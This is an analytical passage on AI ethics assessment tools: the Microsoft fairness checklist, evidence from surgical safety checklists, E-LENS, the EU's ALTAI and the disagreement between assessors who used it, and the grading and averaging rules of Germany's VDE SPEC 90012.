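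Participants mostly expected a product or project manager to take charge, with data scientists helping to decide which items applied. Turning an item into a task was often difficult. One participant loved the item about who gains and loses power through a system, but predicted that colleagues would respond, "Well, what do I do about that?" The same participant wanted to add the fairness questions to the existing privacy review to avoid "review fatigue". This would save time, but the researchers warn that fairness concerns could then get absorbed into privacy.

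It was also unclear who should decide that an item was complete, and several participants wondered whether there should be an approver. Rolls-Royce's framework at least has a reviewer, but a team using the fairness checklist has to create the role itself.

The discussions had benefits too. A data science manager who had used a different ethics checklist said that an early conversation gave the team a kind of shorthand. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, colleagues could refer back to their agreement that they couldn't measure unequal effects without those data. An auditor who saw only the finished form would probably miss this benefit.

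### The evidence from surgery

None of this shows whether a fairness checklist makes systems fairer. The 2020 study ended with a plan to try the checklist in pilot projects, and the 2024 study looked at how people adapt it. Supporters of checklists often draw their evidence of effects from surgery, where researchers have counted deaths and complications.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams confirm the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Deaths fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues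 (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical results in the province before and after hospitals adopted checklists.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | From 1.5% to 0.8% | From 0.71% to 0.65% (not statistically significant) |
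| Complications | From 11.0% to 7.0% | From 3.86% to 3.82% (not statistically significant) |
| How the checklist arrived | A local leader, support from management, feedback on the hospital's weaknesses, and training | Public reporting; most hospitals ran some educational programme, but the province required no team training |
| How researchers knew about its use | Records of six safety steps for each patient | Hospitals' own reports |

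One possible explanation is that many Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist only on paper. More than a third of the province's hospitals started using it in the same month, April 2010, shortly before public reporting began. From then on, reported compliance across the province never fell below 98%. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, doubted such figures in an article titled *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

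The 2009 study gives some reason for doubt. Even with a trained data collector at each hospital, all six safety steps took place for only 56.7% of patients after the checklist arrived, up from 34.2%. Ontario's figure isn't directly comparable because it counts operations for which staff recorded a completed checklist, and that kind of figure can be close to 100% even when staff skip a step for many patients. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell only for those patients, although staff may have been more likely to skip items in the most dangerous cases.

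Poor adoption may not be the whole explanation. Neither study had a control group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, which could have inflated the 2009 result. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, since about 61% of the procedures were outpatient, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. In the 2009 study's four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not a statistically significant change either. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out a halving of deaths but not a modest benefit.

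Later research is also mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including an American study that combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths hardly changed (0.9% before and 1.0% after), but infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. Training may help with some outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee fewer deaths.

In the Ontario study, surgical outcomes showed almost no measurable change despite 98% compliance with the checklist. Similarly, a company's report that all its teams completed a fairness checklist is weak evidence that its products are fairer.

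The comparison with surgery also has limits, mostly because compliance and its effects are harder to measure in AI. Surgical teams confirm that the patient received antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. This is easy to check, and doctors have good reason to believe that it prevents infections. Microsoft's item "Scrutinize system vision" has no such test, and nobody knows how much harm it prevents. Hospitals can also count deaths over 30 days across thousands of similar operations. A comparable study of AI would need many similar systems and an agreed way to count unfair outcomes. The surgical evidence therefore offers some support for pausing at fixed moments to talk, but it can't show that talking makes an AI system fairer.

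### Questions based on hazards

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) try to make checklist questions more testable. They object that most are simple yes/no checks with little guidance on what to do next. They borrow a method from safety engineering that starts with what could go wrong and works back to a requirement, and they tried their approach on a system that shortlists job applicants.

Suppose such a system tells a rejected applicant that the reason was a lack of experience, when the model had in fact relied on the postcode. In E-LENS, the steps from this problem to a checkpoint look like this:

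1. The loss is that users no longer get an explanation of why the system made its choice.
2. The hazard is a wrong explanation.
3. One possible cause is that developers generated the explanations from unsuitable data.
4. The design recommendation is to test the explanations on data similar to what the system will see in use.
5. The requirement is to confirm that the two sets of data are similar, and the verification method is black-box testing, which examines a system only through its inputs and outputs.

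The supplier answers a checklist based on these requirements and attaches evidence. Separate validators check the evidence and send it back if they aren't satisfied. The platform stores the evidence by stage of development, so a regulator can look up what the supplier knew at each point. The aggregation rule for transparency is also stricter than the one for Smart Dubai's score, because a system that fails on traceability, communication or explainability fails the whole principle.

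This is clearly better than a bare question, since each checkpoint comes with a reason and a way to test it, but it still lacks thresholds. For example, one hazard is that explanations have low "faithfulness", meaning that they don't reflect what drove the output, but Zhou and Chen don't define how low is too low. The matching requirement is that the system should display the faithfulness of its explanations, so a system could meet it by displaying a terrible score.

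### A checklist as a reminder

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, October 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. The training framework, by two researchers at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, uses a checklist only to remind people of issues they might forget. The checklist is deliberately incomplete, and filling it in proves nothing about a system. Trainees discuss a case in groups of up to seven, pick out the most serious issues, link them to the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI and choose remedies, typically up to eight.

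One version is for reviewers and another is for designers. In one exercise for designers, a self-driving taxi collects a patient from a hospital in the rain and blocks an ambulance for two minutes. The trainees have to find the design decisions that led to the problem and choose up to eight technical and organisational changes. The limit forces them to set priorities, which is hard to do by ticking boxes.

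That is a reasonable answer to the charge of box-ticking for training, but it works less well for compliance. A company can hold a meeting as mechanically as it can tick a box, and the minutes may look the same whether or not the discussion was serious. The evidence is also thin. About 430 people took part in eleven pilot sessions of the framework, but 250 of them were engineering students at a single event, and only one session, with 15 participants, was for working AI researchers and engineers. Prégent and Grinbaum collected only informal feedback and did not measure what participants had learned.

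In the pilots, people with different jobs saw different problems in the same case. Those with legal training started with privacy and discrimination, many engineers with technical robustness, and policymakers often with discrimination and well-being. Some groups reached agreement after comparing their reasons and others didn't. Prégent and Grinbaum consider such disagreement normal and advise trainers to leave it open. It can be useful in a discussion, but it makes for low reliability in an assessment.

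## The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI, is the European Union's voluntary checklist for organisations that develop, buy or use AI systems. Like Microsoft's checklist, it is meant to get teams to think about and discuss their systems. But its online version also scores each of seven requirements, so people can easily take the result for a measurement. In 2026, researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, compared four assessments of the same system and found that its transparency scores ranged from zero to about 4.

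### From seven requirements to a final list

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Its 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society. In April 2019 they published ethics guidelines, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. According to Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, the group left lawfulness to legal experts and robustness to technical assessment, and concentrated on ethics. It chose four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. It then turned these into seven requirements:

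- human agency and oversight, so that people make their own decisions and can step in
- technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy and resistance to attacks
- privacy and data governance, which covers the quality of data as well as its protection
- transparency, about both the system's decisions and its limitations
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities
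- societal and environmental well-being, including effects on jobs and democracy
- accountability, including audits and redress for people whom the system harms

The guidelines included a first list of questions, which the Commission tested from June to December 2019. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) reports that more than 350 people and organisations took part. Some filled in online questionnaires, and others sent advice through the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. There were also fifty in-depth interviews with companies.

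*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the home page of the online version, lists what the expert group changed in response. The group shortened the list, removed overlaps and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also let users skip questions that their earlier answers had made irrelevant, and cut back on adjectives that people could interpret in different ways. Some of these adjectives remain in the final list, which has questions about "adequate" logging and "appropriate" training material.

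The group published that list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*, on 17 July 2020. A research centre in Cork, Ireland, built the online version.

ALTAI is still in use. The Commission strongly encourages applicants to Horizon Europe, its research funding programme, to use it if their projects involve AI. The training framework by Prégent and Grinbaum groups its remedies under ALTAI's seven requirements. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the preamble to the EU's AI Act also refers to the 2019 guidelines. The Act's binding duties, however, are separate from the checklist.

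### Questions, chart and recommendations

ALTAI has more than one hundred questions. Many come in pairs, one about a risk and another about what the team did to reduce it. For example, one question is whether users could come to rely too much on the system, and the next is whether the team has procedures to prevent this.

Most of the questions begin with "Did you", so they cover process more than outcome. For example, one is whether the team staged an attack on the system to test its security, and a team could truthfully answer yes even if the attack succeeded.

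As with Microsoft's checklist, each team chooses its own definition of fairness. The team has to say whether it considered alternatives, consulted the affected communities and chose a way to measure the result, but the expert group sets no limit on differences between groups of people.

The group recommends that people with different jobs complete the list together, including developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. They can leave out questions or add their own. Before they start, they should assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Radclyffe and colleagues object that this assessment has no effect on the ALTAI score, even though a serious breach of rights ought to matter more than almost anything else on the list.

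The online version is colour-coded, as the expert group explains in *How to complete ALTAI*. Answers to white questions describe the system, answers to blue questions feed into the recommendations, and red text marks where the team rates its own compliance with a requirement. At the end, the team gets a list of recommendations and a radar chart with one axis for each of the seven requirements. Higher scores appear further from the centre. Only the organisation can see its results.

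ALTAI has no pass mark. The expert group describes the results as "solely meant to help you identify the areas of improvement". In a disclaimer, its members offer no guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI complies with the seven requirements, and accept no liability for damage caused by relying on the results.

The recommendations are often too general to act on. For example, one question is whether the team put measures in place to ensure the system's "integrity, robustness and overall security" against attacks, and the matching recommendation is to put such measures in place. A team that answered no still has to work out what those measures should be.

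Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, encountered this problem when they guided organisations through ALTAI. They added a table in which a team describes each risk, rates its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and records who would be harmed and what to do about it. For a facial recognition system, the team rated the risk that people would have no way to avoid it at 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact. They proposed guidance for the firms installing the system, including providing separate entrances for people who didn't want to use it. Such guidance is much more useful than a recommendation to respect human autonomy.

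### Transparency from definition to score

The expert group divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication, and the published list has 13 questions about these. The table's last column shows who would probably have to answer them if a company had bought the system from a supplier.

| Part | Number of questions | Example | Who could answer for a bought-in system |
|---|---|---|---|
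| Traceability | 6 | Can the team trace which model or rules led to a decision? | Mostly the supplier |
| Explainability | 2 | Does the team continuously survey users on whether they understand the decisions? | Mostly the company that uses the system |
| Communication | 5 | Did the team tell users about the system's limitations, such as its error rates? | The company, with figures from the supplier |

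Suppose a team logs every decision, can trace each one to a version of the model, and has told users about the error rates, but has never surveyed those users. The team answers the questions accordingly and rates its own compliance with the transparency requirement. The online tool then displays a number on the transparency axis.

The expert group doesn't explain how the tool calculates this number. The colour code suggests that the team's own rating matters most, but Radclyffe and colleagues found that users can't tell how much each question contributes to the score or what the tool does with written answers. The team therefore can't work out how much its score would rise if it surveyed its users. Smart Dubai, by contrast, published its scoring formula, so anyone can find the faults in it.

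The link between scores and recommendations is also unclear. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) assessed an AI system for factories. The system scored lower on human agency and societal well-being than on the other requirements, yet the tool produced no recommendations for either. This could happen if the scores come from the red ratings and the recommendations from the blue questions, but users can't check whether they do.

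### Four assessments of one recommender

In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026) tested whether ALTAI works for a system that a company has bought. The unnamed company runs a Norwegian platform for buying and selling used goods. It had bought an AI component that recommends products to users based on their interests, browsing, past purchases and demographics.

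The three researchers first mapped the steps of a purchase, from search to delivery, to see where AI played a part. They then limited the assessment to the recommender. Between them, they had expertise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They studied ALTAI together, and each tried out the questions on human agency and oversight. They noted and discussed what was unclear.

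After this practice round, each researcher completed the whole list alone, using information from the company and their own inspection of the service. A senior manager and a senior technical employee from the company completed a fourth assessment together.

The researchers had no full description of the recommender's design, no documentation of its training data, and no results from performance, bias or security tests. They chose not to seek these from the supplier, because companies that buy AI often have to manage without them. The company's staff couldn't answer several questions about how the component works. The technical lead explained that the company had "bought standard off-the-shelf products".

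| Assessor | Transparency | Other high or middling scores | Other low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0 | Privacy (moderate) | Fairness (0); the rest low to middling |
| Analyst 2 | About 3 | Most requirements (about 3) | Technical robustness (about 1.5) |
| Analyst 3 | About 3 | Societal and environmental well-being (3.5 to 4); accountability (about 3) | Fairness (below 1) |
| Company | About 4 | Privacy (about 4) | The other five requirements (about 1 to 1.5) |

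The four assessments came closest to agreeing on technical robustness and safety, which tended to score low in all of them. Analyst 3 gave the recommender its best score on societal and environmental well-being, while the company gave it one of its worst.

Self-interest may have contributed to the company's favorable rating of its own system on transparency, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. The company gave the system low scores on five of the seven requirements, and Analyst 2, an outsider, gave higher scores on most of them.

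### Why the assessors disagreed

Tokas and colleagues attribute the variation partly to differences in expertise, interpretation and assumptions, and partly to the missing documentation. For transparency, they also cite the assessors' different roles and access to information. The company's employees would know, for example, what the platform tells its users, but an outsider might not.

Access to information is a weaker explanation for the gap between the analysts' scores. The three worked under similar conditions and had practised together, though on only one requirement. One still gave transparency a zero, while the other two gave it about 3.

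The analysts' scores probably differed because they handled missing information differently. ALTAI has no "don't know" option and little room for marking a question as irrelevant, so the analysts had to guess. For example, if asked whether anyone could trace a recommendation back to the data behind it, one analyst might see no evidence and answer no, while another might assume that a commercial supplier keeps such records and answer yes. They would know equally little about the recommender, but one chart would show a bad system and the other a decent one. Tokas and colleagues say that Analyst 1's low scores could mean either great uncertainty or a poor opinion of the system.

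Assessors can also understand the same words differently. In *Applying the ALTAI framework to a credit scoring algorithm for mortgages*, Barrué, Cortés and colleagues used ALTAI to interview employees of de Volksbank, a Dutch bank, about a model that estimates how likely mortgage applicants are to default. The employees took "risk" to mean credit risk, not risk to people, and "discrimination" to mean the model's ability to tell good debtors from bad ones, which the bank wants. The interviewers noticed the confusion and could explain what they meant. An employee who filled in the online form alone might have reported excellent discrimination without realising they had misunderstood the question.

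Some disagreement would remain even if all assessors had the same documents and understood the questions the same way. Technical robustness is largely a matter of fact that test results could settle, but judgments about societal well-being and fairness also depend on values. For example, two well-informed people could disagree about whether a recommender that sells more used goods helps the environment by replacing new products or harms it by encouraging people to buy more. Tokas and colleagues conclude that better documentation can reduce disagreements caused by missing information, but that assessors can only make their differences in values explicit and record them.

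The study can't show how much each cause contributed, as the researchers acknowledge. It covers one recommender and four assessments, and each analyst had a different background. If the data protection specialist gave lower scores, for instance, nobody could tell whether such specialists are generally stricter or only this one was. The study also doesn't show how well ALTAI works when the documentation is complete, or whether the recommender is trustworthy. A more informative test would have several people with similar training score the same system twice, first without the supplier's documents and then with them.

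Even so, four assessments are enough to show that the scores can depend heavily on the assessor. The analysts were also better prepared than many users would be, since they had studied the list together and discussed the unclear questions. A company that gives the form to one busy employee would probably get a less reliable result.

### Systems bought from a supplier

The expert group intended ALTAI for organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it, but many of its questions require a developer's knowledge. This was a particular problem when assessing fairness. A recommender can keep promoting products that are already popular, learn from clicks on its own suggestions, or treat people differently because of their age or gender. Without the supplier's data or test results, the researchers could only examine how the service behaved and the controls around it.

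Some of ALTAI's advice didn't suit the recommender either. It suggests installing a "stop button", which makes sense for a robot but is hard to interpret for an online shop. The company told the researchers that the analysis was "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender's quality, because the questions seemed to be meant for firms that develop their own algorithms.

Other questionnaires have the same problem. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024), a review of 34 papers on ways to evaluate trustworthy AI, reported that companies can struggle to complete questionnaires because they know too little about the external data their systems use.

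Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) had earlier looked at a similar division from the supplier's side. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, they applied ALTAI to SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. They imagined a company developing SMIRK for a carmaker. Most of the list was relevant, but they set aside the questions on communication with users and on accessibility, because the carmaker designs the dashboard. They also set aside every question on society and the environment, which they considered too broad for the supplier of one component.

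These decisions are reasonable for a supplier. But the carmaker might know as little about SMIRK's training data as the Norwegian company knew about its recommender's. If the supplier and the carmaker completed ALTAI separately, each would have to guess at or skip the questions that only the other could answer, and neither chart would describe the car as a whole. A buyer could avoid some of these gaps by requiring the supplier's answers in the contract, though a small company may not have the bargaining power to insist.

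Borg and colleagues concluded that an ALTAI-compliant SMIRK was possible. They were judging a plan, since the company was fictional and many of its measures, such as safety certification and fairness training, were hypothetical. They were more critical of the list itself, finding that its accountability questions largely repeated those on safety and transparency, despite the expert group's efforts to remove overlaps. They also wanted separate versions for different stages of development and examples from particular industries. Five years later, Tokas and colleagues were still recommending that the list adapt to the industry and the assessor's role.

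Research projects can be even further from the finished product. Stahl and Leach turned ALTAI into a survey for the Human Brain Project, a ten-year EU project with more than 500 people. Of the 115 responses they analysed, 75 came from people who said they didn't work with AI. Another 26 said they didn't use or develop a significant AI system, meaning one designed to interact with humans in a way that may affect individuals or society. The survey ended there for both groups, which left 14 people to answer the ethics questions.

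Several of the 14 replied that the issues would depend on how others later applied their work. One said the team had not integrated AI ethics into development at all, because it was training a neural network and had no ethical concerns. Stahl and Leach found that the researchers knew about the main ethical concerns in general, but many had a more limited grasp of how these applied to their own work.

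Stahl and Leach's survey wasn't a strict test of ALTAI, because they changed some of the questions and surveyed individuals, whereas the expert group recommends a team whose members have different skills. Stahl and Leach expect many other EU projects to take the same shortcut, however. The survey also relied on respondents to decide whether their work counted as AI, and some were unsure. A researcher who wrongly answered no would have skipped all the questions that might have revealed a problem.

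### Discussing a system and scoring it

Tokas and colleagues found that ALTAI helped them structure their discussion, reach a shared understanding of the requirements and notice possible problems with the recommender. They also warn that its charts "should not be interpreted as objective measurements of trustworthiness". These conclusions are consistent because comparing the four charts showed the assessors where they disagreed and what they should discuss. A company that completes the list once gets a single chart and can't see how much another assessor's chart would differ.

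The evidence that ALTAI improves discussion is modest. It comes mainly from the researchers' own experience, and they didn't compare ALTAI with another checklist or an ordinary meeting. The bank trial offers some support, since one employee said the interview had already deepened their awareness of ethical questions. Barrué and colleagues attributed much of this effect to the conversation and thought a self-assessment form would have had much less impact.

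The interviews also produced specific findings, any of which a manager could act on without a score. People at the bank had reported two cases of algorithmic bias, and the bank responded by giving users guidelines instead of changing the algorithm. Neither case led to a systematic search for other biases. The bank agreed that it should avoid unfairness but had no settled definition of fairness and no way to measure it.

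Radclyffe and colleagues had more confidence in the scores. In their 2023 review, they praised ALTAI as an objective tool that reduces a governance review to a number, and they wanted companies to be able to compare their results with those of similar firms, as with credit ratings. The Norwegian results are a serious problem for that proposal, because if assessors can differ by 4 points on the same system, a ranking of companies would partly reflect who filled in the form.

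Their review also found weaknesses that would remain even if assessors agreed. ALTAI applies the same standard however dangerous a system is, whether it assigns aircraft seats or flies the aircraft. It also does not adjust for a company's size or experience, which could discourage a start-up from publishing a low but reasonable score.

Some developers already use the scores to decide whether they need to do more. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) uses ALTAI to assess AgeX, a system that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. The lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. In response to the lowest score, the team added a disclaimer to the software that affirms its respect for human autonomy. The team also discussed ways to reduce environmental harm, and concluded that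 the other five requirements needed no further changes.

The team may have been right about AgeX, but the scores don't justify that conclusion. ALTAI has no threshold above which a system needs no more work, and a difference of a few tenths is much smaller than the disagreements over the recommender. The disclaimer is also a weak remedy, because it doesn't give users any more control over the system.

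Tokas and colleagues recommend changes that would make such mistakes less likely. The tool should let assessors state how confident they are in each answer and explain their assumptions, and it should carry that uncertainty through to the results. It should also link each of its recommendations to the answers that triggered it. A reader could then see whether Analyst 1 gave the recommender a zero for transparency because the system was opaque or because the analyst didn't know.

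## The German VDE specification: grades from A to G

VDE SPEC 90012 is a German specification for grading AI products from A to G, much as the energy label grades refrigerators. A product gets one letter for each of five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The whole calculation is public, whereas users of ALTAI's online version can't find out how it calculates its scores. Anyone can work out that a product could get a B for transparency even if its maker has no record of where the training data came from.

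VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, published the specification in April 2022. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) set out its questions, grades and rules in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. They worked with a project group from companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP, several universities, and the testing company TÜV Süd. The consortia that develop such documents for VDE need not include every interested party, so the specification reflects the views of its project group rather than a national consensus.

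### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The specification uses a model from the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group, whose members came from fields including computer science, philosophy and engineering. The model is called VCIO after its four levels:

- A **value** is the group's term for a principle, such as transparency.
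- A **criterion** defines when a product fulfils or violates the value. One criterion for transparency is the documentation of data sets.
- An **indicator** is a sign that helps an assessor judge whether the product meets the criterion, which people usually can't observe directly. An example is the question "Is the data's origin documented?"
- An **observable** is a fact that the assessor can establish and that fixes the level of the indicator, such as the existence of a completed form describing the data.

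The levels run from an ethical aim down to a fact, but the group states that "it is not possible to derive the lower levels from the higher ones" by deduction. At each level, people have to decide again what matters, and the group wants them to negotiate those decisions in the light of scientific and technical knowledge. Mittelstadt made much the same argument against relying on principles, but it is more striking coming from people who were proposing a way to measure ethics. Hauschke and Hildebrandt repeat the group's passage in the specification.

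The group illustrates the problem with a lake. Everyone may agree that its water quality matters, but people who drink the water and people who fish in it will choose different criteria. Both can use the phosphate level as an indicator. A low level is good for drinking water, while fish do better with more phosphate. Whether a given measurement is good or bad therefore depends on the criteria chosen beforehand.

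The 2020 report and the 2022 specification both include a question about the data's origin, but the best answer changed from comprehensive logging of all training and operating data, with version control, to a structured datasheet, a standard form that describes a data set. A team with excellent logs and no datasheet would have been at the top of the first scale but would probably get a C on the second. Environmental sustainability also changed, from a separate value to a part of fairness. The group had called its examples work in progress, so changes were to be expected. But the idea of transparency hadn't changed in those two years, and no one could have used it to choose between the scales.

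### The grades for one question

The question about the data's origin is indicator T1.1, the first of 53 in the specification. Its grades are as follows.

| Grade | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| A | Structured datasheets with details of who collected the data, how they did it and how they handled the data |
| B | Structured datasheets on the same points, with some information missing |
| C | Incomplete information on the same points, without structured datasheets |
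| D | Only general information about the data's origin |
| E and F | No description |
| G | No documentation |

Suppose a company builds a hiring tool and notes only that the training data is old job applications. That is general information, so the tool gets a D. If the team adds a few lines about who exported the applications and how staff removed the names, the tool gets a C. If the team moves this information to a datasheet but leaves some fields empty, the tool gets a B.

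The grade descriptions improve on Smart Dubai's choice between Full, Partial and None, because an assessor can compare the record with them. Two assessors will probably agree on whether a datasheet exists, but they may still disagree about how much can be missing before an A becomes a B. The description of a B is also confusing, since it combines "detailed information" with "few (not all) information". A complete record in ordinary prose doesn't fit any of the grades, because it has too much information for a C and the wrong format for a B.

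If a product uses several data sets, the worst one determines the grade. A company that documents nine data sets perfectly and forgets the tenth gets a G on T1.1. This strict rule makes sense because the undocumented data could be the source of a problem.

However, the grade measures the quality of the record, not the quality of the data. A company that carefully documents how it copied people's photographs without permission can get an A. Most of the other indicators also concern documents and procedures. For the fairness metrics indicator, an A requires several metrics that match the team's definition of fairness, collaboration with the groups concerned, and public documentation. It doesn't require good results, so a hiring tool could get an A even if its published metrics showed a large gap between men and women.

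One of the few exceptions is the indicator on renewable energy for the data centres used in development. A share of at least 80% earns a C, 60% a D, 40% an E and 20% an F. Two assessors with the same electricity records should reach the same grade.

### From 53 indicators to five letters

The assessor combines the grades for the 53 indicators into grades for 15 criteria, and these into grades for the five values. Each letter has a score: A is 0, B is 1, C is 2, D is 3, E is 4, F is 5 and G is 6. A high score is therefore bad. The calculation for a criterion has four steps:

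1. The assessor leaves out any indicator marked as skippable that doesn't apply to the product.
2. The assessor checks for a negative anchor indicator, which stands for a necessary condition. If its grade is G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation stops. With any better grade, it counts as an ordinary indicator.
3. The assessor checks for a positive anchor indicator, which stands for a sufficient condition. If its grade is A, the whole criterion gets an A. With any lower grade, it also counts as an ordinary indicator.
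4. If neither anchor has settled the matter, the assessor adds up the scores, divides the total by the number of indicators that remain, rounds the result to the "next integer" and turns it back into a letter.

The grade for a value is the rounded average of the scores for its criteria. All criteria have the same weight, and there are no anchors at this level.

The rule on skipping is fairer than Smart Dubai's treatment of "Not applicable", but read literally, it would let a product without any human oversight skip the entire criterion on human oversight. Five of the nine skippable indicators make up that criterion, and each applies only to systems with a certain kind of oversight, such as a person who makes the final decision. Hauschke and Hildebrandt don't explain how to grade a criterion that has no indicators left.

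More seriously, averages can hide a complete failure. Suppose a bank buys a system that recommends whether to grant loans. The criterion on intelligibility has four indicators. The system gets an A on three and a G on the fourth, because nobody adapted its explanations to loan applicants. The average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 6) ÷ 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, so the criterion gets a C.

If the system gets an A on the other three transparency criteria, its average for transparency is (2 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, which rounds to 1, so the label shows a B. The system fails the people whose loans it decides, but a customer could easily read the B as slightly short of perfect.

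The same thing can happen with other indicators. In each row of the table, the product gets an A on everything except the failure described.

| Failure | Grade for the criterion | Grade for the value |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations suited to the people affected | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so C | Transparency: 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so B |
| No record of the data's origin | 6 ÷ 2 = 3, so D | Transparency: 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, so B |
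| No documentation of data sets at all | 12 ÷ 2 = 6, so G | Transparency: 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so C |
| The organisation breaks the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 6 ÷ 1 = 6, so G | Privacy: 6 ÷ 3 = 2, so C |

The last row is the hardest to defend. A company could break data protection law, for example by keeping customer records too long, and still sell a product with a C for privacy.

Negative anchors are meant to prevent such results, but the specification's tables don't mark any indicator as one. The only anchor they mark is a positive one, which gives the criterion on protecting personal data an A if the maker can justify the claim that a data set contains no personal data. Adding negative anchors would have a limited effect, because each one directly lowers only the grade of its own criterion. If the indicator on explanations were a negative anchor, intelligibility would fall from C to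 G, but transparency would fall only from B to C. The result for the company that breaks the GDPR wouldn't change, because the indicator on GDPR compliance is the only one in its criterion.

Giving every criterion the same weight also gives some indicators much more influence than others. Fairness has three criteria. The one on fairness during development has seven indicators, including whether the team analysed its data for harmful bias, so that analysis determines one twenty-first of the fairness score. The one on ecological sustainability has only three, including how the company disposes of electronic waste, so waste disposal determines one ninth. Both may belong on a label, but few people would expect waste disposal to count more than twice as much as bias analysis towards a fairness grade.

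### Two meanings of "the next integer"

The instruction to round to the "next integer" can mean the nearest whole number or the next one up. If four indicators get A, A, A and F, their average is 1.25. Rounding to the nearest number gives 1, which is a B, while rounding up gives 2, which is a C. In their example, Hauschke and Hildebrandt round 0.5 to 1, which is correct under both readings. They probably meant the nearest number, and the confusion may come from translation, because the German word *nächste* can mean either "next" or "nearest".

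The difference can affect the label. Suppose a company never analyses its data for bias but gets an A on every other fairness indicator. The first criterion averages 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86, which rounds to 1 under either reading. Fairness as a whole then averages 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The product gets a B for fairness if the assessor rounds up, and an A if the assessor rounds to the nearest number.

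If assessors always rounded up, an A for a value would be demanding and informative, because it would mean that every indicator had an A, except any overridden by a positive anchor. If they round to the nearest number, a value may get an A even though one of its indicators has a G. A buyer comparing labels from two assessors would need to know which rule each had used, a source of unreliability that VDE could remove by changing one word.

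### Unequal steps

Averaging letter grades is questionable even with a clear rounding rule, because the letters only give an order. A B is better than a C, but the grades don't show by how much. Converting the letters to the numbers 0 to 6 assumes that every step is the same size.

On T1.1, for example, replacing a full datasheet with a vague record (A to D) lowers the score by three points, and so does replacing a vague record with no record (D to G). That could be right, but Hauschke and Hildebrandt don't give a reason for it. A G on one indicator also counts the same as a G on any other in the same criterion, whatever harm each failure might cause.

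The numbers assigned to the letter grades affect the results. Suppose one product gets A, A, A and G on a criterion, and another gets four Cs. Under the specification's scores, their averages are 1.5 and 2, so both get a C. If a G counted as 10 instead of 6, the letters would still be in the same order, but the first product would average 2.5 and get a D. The indicator grades give no reason to prefer either set of scores, so choosing one requires an ethical judgement about how bad a complete failure is compared with several moderate weaknesses.

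### The case for minimum requirements

In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group had advised against averaging grades. It compared school mathematics, where a pupil can make up for a D on one test with a B on the next and finish with a C, with ratings of water quality, where a bad phosphate level lowers the overall rating however good the salt level is. The group recommended the water-quality method, so that a product would have to meet a set of minimum requirements for each grade.

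The group reasoned that the indicators are necessary conditions, so success on one can't make up for failure on another. Checking a system for bias, for example, has no effect if the team doesn't deal with the bias it finds. But the group noted that a company has little reason to improve an indicator beyond the minimum if the label doesn't change, so it suggested adding a plus sign for products with a certain number of higher grades.

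Andreas Hauschke contributed to both documents, but the specification doesn't explain the change to averages. An average is less sensitive to a single disagreement, so it may well be more reliable. If the lowest grade always decided the result, one mistake by an assessor could give a good product a G. Many products would probably also have at least one bad grade among the 12 transparency indicators, and a label on which nearly everything got an F or a G wouldn't help buyers much.

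The group's proposal was more flexible than a simple lowest-grade rule. A B for transparency could require at least a B on the data's origin but only a D on some less important indicator. To set these minimum grades, people would have to agree on what each grade requires, and the group expected this to take extensive negotiation with everyone involved. An average avoids that negotiation, which may be why it appealed to the project group, but it also hides the judgements that the negotiation would have made public.

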